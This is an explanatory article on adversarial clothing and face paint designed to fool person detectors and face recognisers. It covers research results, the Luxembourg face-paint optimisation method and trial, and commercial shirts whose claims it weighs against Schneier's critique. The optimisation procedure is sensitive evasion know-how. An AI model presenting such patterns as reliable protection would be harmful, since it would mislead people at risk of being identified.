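A team from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab designed a T-shirt pattern to fool person detectors even as the wearer changes pose. It fooled YOLOv2, a program that finds people and objects in pictures, in up to 79% of digital tests and 63% of physical ones, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu et al. (2022) used a repeating texture so that garments of any shape would work from several angles. In *Physically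 Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pattern over whole video sequences rather than one frame at a time, as they said most methods do. They reported that their printed garments reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

### Face paint that anyone can copy

Glasses, stickers and 3D-printed masks must be made carefully, and some adversarial make-up needs a separate calculation for each wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues wanted one pattern that anybody could paint on their face. The group works at the University of Luxembourg, and the country's army paid for the research.

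They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, which a program can describe with a width, an angle and a few colours. Each band had to be at least a sixteenth of the picture's width, since nobody could paint very fine ones. In a stricter mode, each colour also had to be within four brightness steps of a colour from a fixed set.

The program finds and aligns each face, marks its parts and lays the pattern over the chosen areas like thin paint:

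painted photo = 0.6 × photo + 0.4 × pattern

It then measures the cosine similarity between the painted photos' embeddings and reference embeddings of the same people. It uses the gradient to adjust the width, angle and colours so that the average similarity falls. The search ends after 500 steps, or earlier if 100 steps bring no improvement. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran it on four networks, with ten random starts for each, using photos of 1,680 people.

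The researchers slightly changed the colours, width and angle of each finished pattern to test how precise it needed to be. They did this instead of using expectation over transformations, which would have added random lighting or distances during the search. Recognition accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but by about four points on three of the ten networks tested.

The patterns transferred well between networks. Chevrons computed on FaceNet, a convolutional network, lowered the accuracy of TransFace, a vision transformer, to 36.4%, while chevrons computed on TransFace itself lowered it to 46.6%. Having so few adjustable numbers may help the patterns transfer, as it may with DARE-GP's three tones.

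A flat overlay does not follow the shape of the face, so the group also had ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, paint the patterns onto 92 photos of 32 people. They gave it the pattern, the original photo and a blended example. To check that redrawing alone did not change a person's identity, they also had it redraw photos without any pattern, and every network still scored at least 98% on those.

### From simulated paint to real paint

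Borsukiewicz and colleagues then painted 20 people with three patterns: a random one, the best chevrons from the simulation and the best stripes with restricted colours. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to apply. They took 1,120 photos in five poses and at two distances. They photographed each person on a single day in good, even light, conditions that make recognition much easier than on a street.

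The table gives the percentage of same-person comparisons that the networks got right, averaged over seven convolutional networks and three vision transformers. The simulated figures are for the faces that ChatGPT painted.

| Pattern | Convolutional, simulated | Convolutional, real | Transformers, simulated | Transformers, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Random | 85.5 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 98.0 |
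| Best chevrons | 17.1 | 74.7 | 47.5 | 93.1 |
| Stripes, restricted colours | 62.2 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 94.3 |

The researchers concluded that the simulation overestimated the effect but generally kept patterns and networks in the right order. The average order of the patterns was the same on real faces, but there were only three patterns to compare. The chevrons beat the stripes by 43 points in simulation and by less than 3 on real faces, where the stripes did slightly better against three of the ten networks.

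The simulation predicted the order of the networks less well. IR18, a small convolutional network, recognised 16.8% of faces with simulated chevrons, the fifth-lowest score, but 97.2% with real chevrons, the highest score. The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Somebody choosing between patterns could use this simulation to discard the worst ones, but not to predict which recognisers the paint would fool.

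Borsukiewicz and colleagues also concluded that vision transformers resist the patterns much better than convolutional networks. The simulation supports this, but in the real trial, training data may explain much of the difference. TransFace and three of the convolutional networks were trained on the same collection of photos, and against real chevrons TransFace scored 90.7% while those three averaged 90.8%. The networks that did worst were trained on older collections or computer-generated faces.

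Even where the paint failed, it usually lowered the similarity scores towards the threshold. The researchers therefore expect it to work better against searches of huge galleries, which use a stricter threshold. Several participants said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, which fits that explanation. But Face ID also uses infrared light and depth, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary street camera. A street camera also films a passer-by for several seconds, and the operator needs only one matching frame.

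Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not test a recogniser trained on painted faces, which an operator could build by adding the published pattern to photos it already has. The researchers see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive and do not promise anonymity. They acknowledge that covering the face would be simpler and more effective.

### Finding a person and naming one

Face paint is meant to stop a recogniser from identifying someone, while most clothing with adversarial prints is meant to stop a person detector, such as YOLO, from drawing a box around the wearer's body. If the clothing works, the system may fail to count or follow the wearer, or to alert a guard.

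Clothing with a pattern that defeats a person detector does not by itself hide the wearer's identity, because the face recogniser receives only the cropped face. The clothing can prevent identification only if it also disrupts the face detector, or if the system looks for faces only where it has already found a body. Evading a person detector is therefore weak evidence of protection from face recognition.

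Some shirts carry pictures of faces, which may lead a system to process the wrong face. Operators can counter this with a simple check of whether each face is where the person's head should be. Biometric Update's *T-shirts have become a facial recognition threat* reports that researchers did this by combining a face detector with a person detector, and caught every such shirt in their database.

### The makers' evidence

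The fashion brand Cap_able offered the first 100 of its printed T-shirts in July 2025. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that, as evidence that the shirts work, the brand cites up to "75 percent orange confidence" from the object detector YOLO, meaning that YOLO classified its target as probably an orange. This figure is the shirt's best score, not how often it works, and it doesn't show whether a recogniser could identify the wearer's face.

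In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert in action. In Weckert's demonstration, YOLO marks every passer-by as a person except the wearer. Weckert used a generic open-source detector, makes no claim about any government system and accepts that no pattern defeats every system. Other sellers are less cautious. Adversarial Apparel, for example, promises that its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection together.

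Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, has attracted the most money and attention. His project, noRecognition, had raised more than $130,000 on Kickstarter by the end of August 2026, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. His program tests a pattern on detection software, adjusts it if the software still finds the covered object, and uses each result to learn which features work. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reported Swearingen's claims that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tried.

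hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell*, an amateur-radio blog's account of Swearingen's research, gives a more modest picture. It lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. In simulation, clothing that covered the whole body hid its wearer from a detector taken from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. The figure for YOLOv5 was 90%. The blog gives no success rate against either recogniser.

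The tests do have two strengths. According to the blog, Swearingen scores the patterns on people who played no part in the search, and he compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size so that it doesn't get credit merely for covering the body. But a detector that misses someone in 62% of pictures still finds them in 38%, and a video contains many pictures. Folds and distance can also spoil the effect on real fabric, according to the blog. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, likewise reported promising results but "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

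The first public test took place at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a number-plate camera made by Flock. Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective," but TechSpot gives no figures for the test. Even a complete success would show only that a pattern can prevent a car from being detected, not that a shirt can hide a person, let alone that person's identity. Swearingen's interview with the podcast covered why person detection and face recognition are different problems, but in the title of his talk at the Black Hat conference that month, he asked whether clothing could fool facial recognition.

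### Schneier's objection

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier liked the idea of such clothing but worried that it was mostly "security theater", a show of security without much substance. He didn't want people to "mistakenly rely on this stuff", arguing that nobody has reason to trust the technology without serious testing and that even a tested pattern could stop working when the system's operator updates the software.

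The Luxembourg trial supports his first point, since a pattern that seemed to defeat most recognisers in simulation had little effect on several of them when tested on real faces. The history of Fawkes supports the second. The wearer can at least change clothes later, but an operator can still run newer detectors on video that has already been recorded.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that operators cannot train on them, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*. Secrecy may delay retraining until cameras have filmed enough customers wearing the patterns. It also prevents outsiders from testing them, so buyers have to rely on the maker's word, which is what worried Schneier.

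People can also wear the clothes as a protest, which doesn't depend on how often they prevent recognition. Schneier quotes a critic named Bell, who says that none of the products are "tried and tested" but that fashion is also "a visible sign of resistance". Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, similarly judged that the clothing worked better as a statement than as reliable protection. However, people who could be arrested or attacked if a camera identified them need to know how often the clothing works.

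### A camera that protects the people it films

CamPro, a system presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, changes how a camera's image processor adjusts colour and brightness so that the pictures resist face recognition from the start. The change happens after light reaches the sensor, so no pattern has to survive printing, folds or distance. In Zhang and colleagues' table of privacy filters, CamPro is the only one of 13 pixel-level methods that works in the device. Users apply the other 12 before uploading a picture, which leaves an unprotected original that could leak.

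CamPro works only if whoever controls the camera agrees to use it. A family might use it on a camera that checks whether an elderly relative has fallen, and a shop might use it on one that counts customers. Police looking for people on a watchlist would not use it, and passers-by cannot tell which settings a camera uses.
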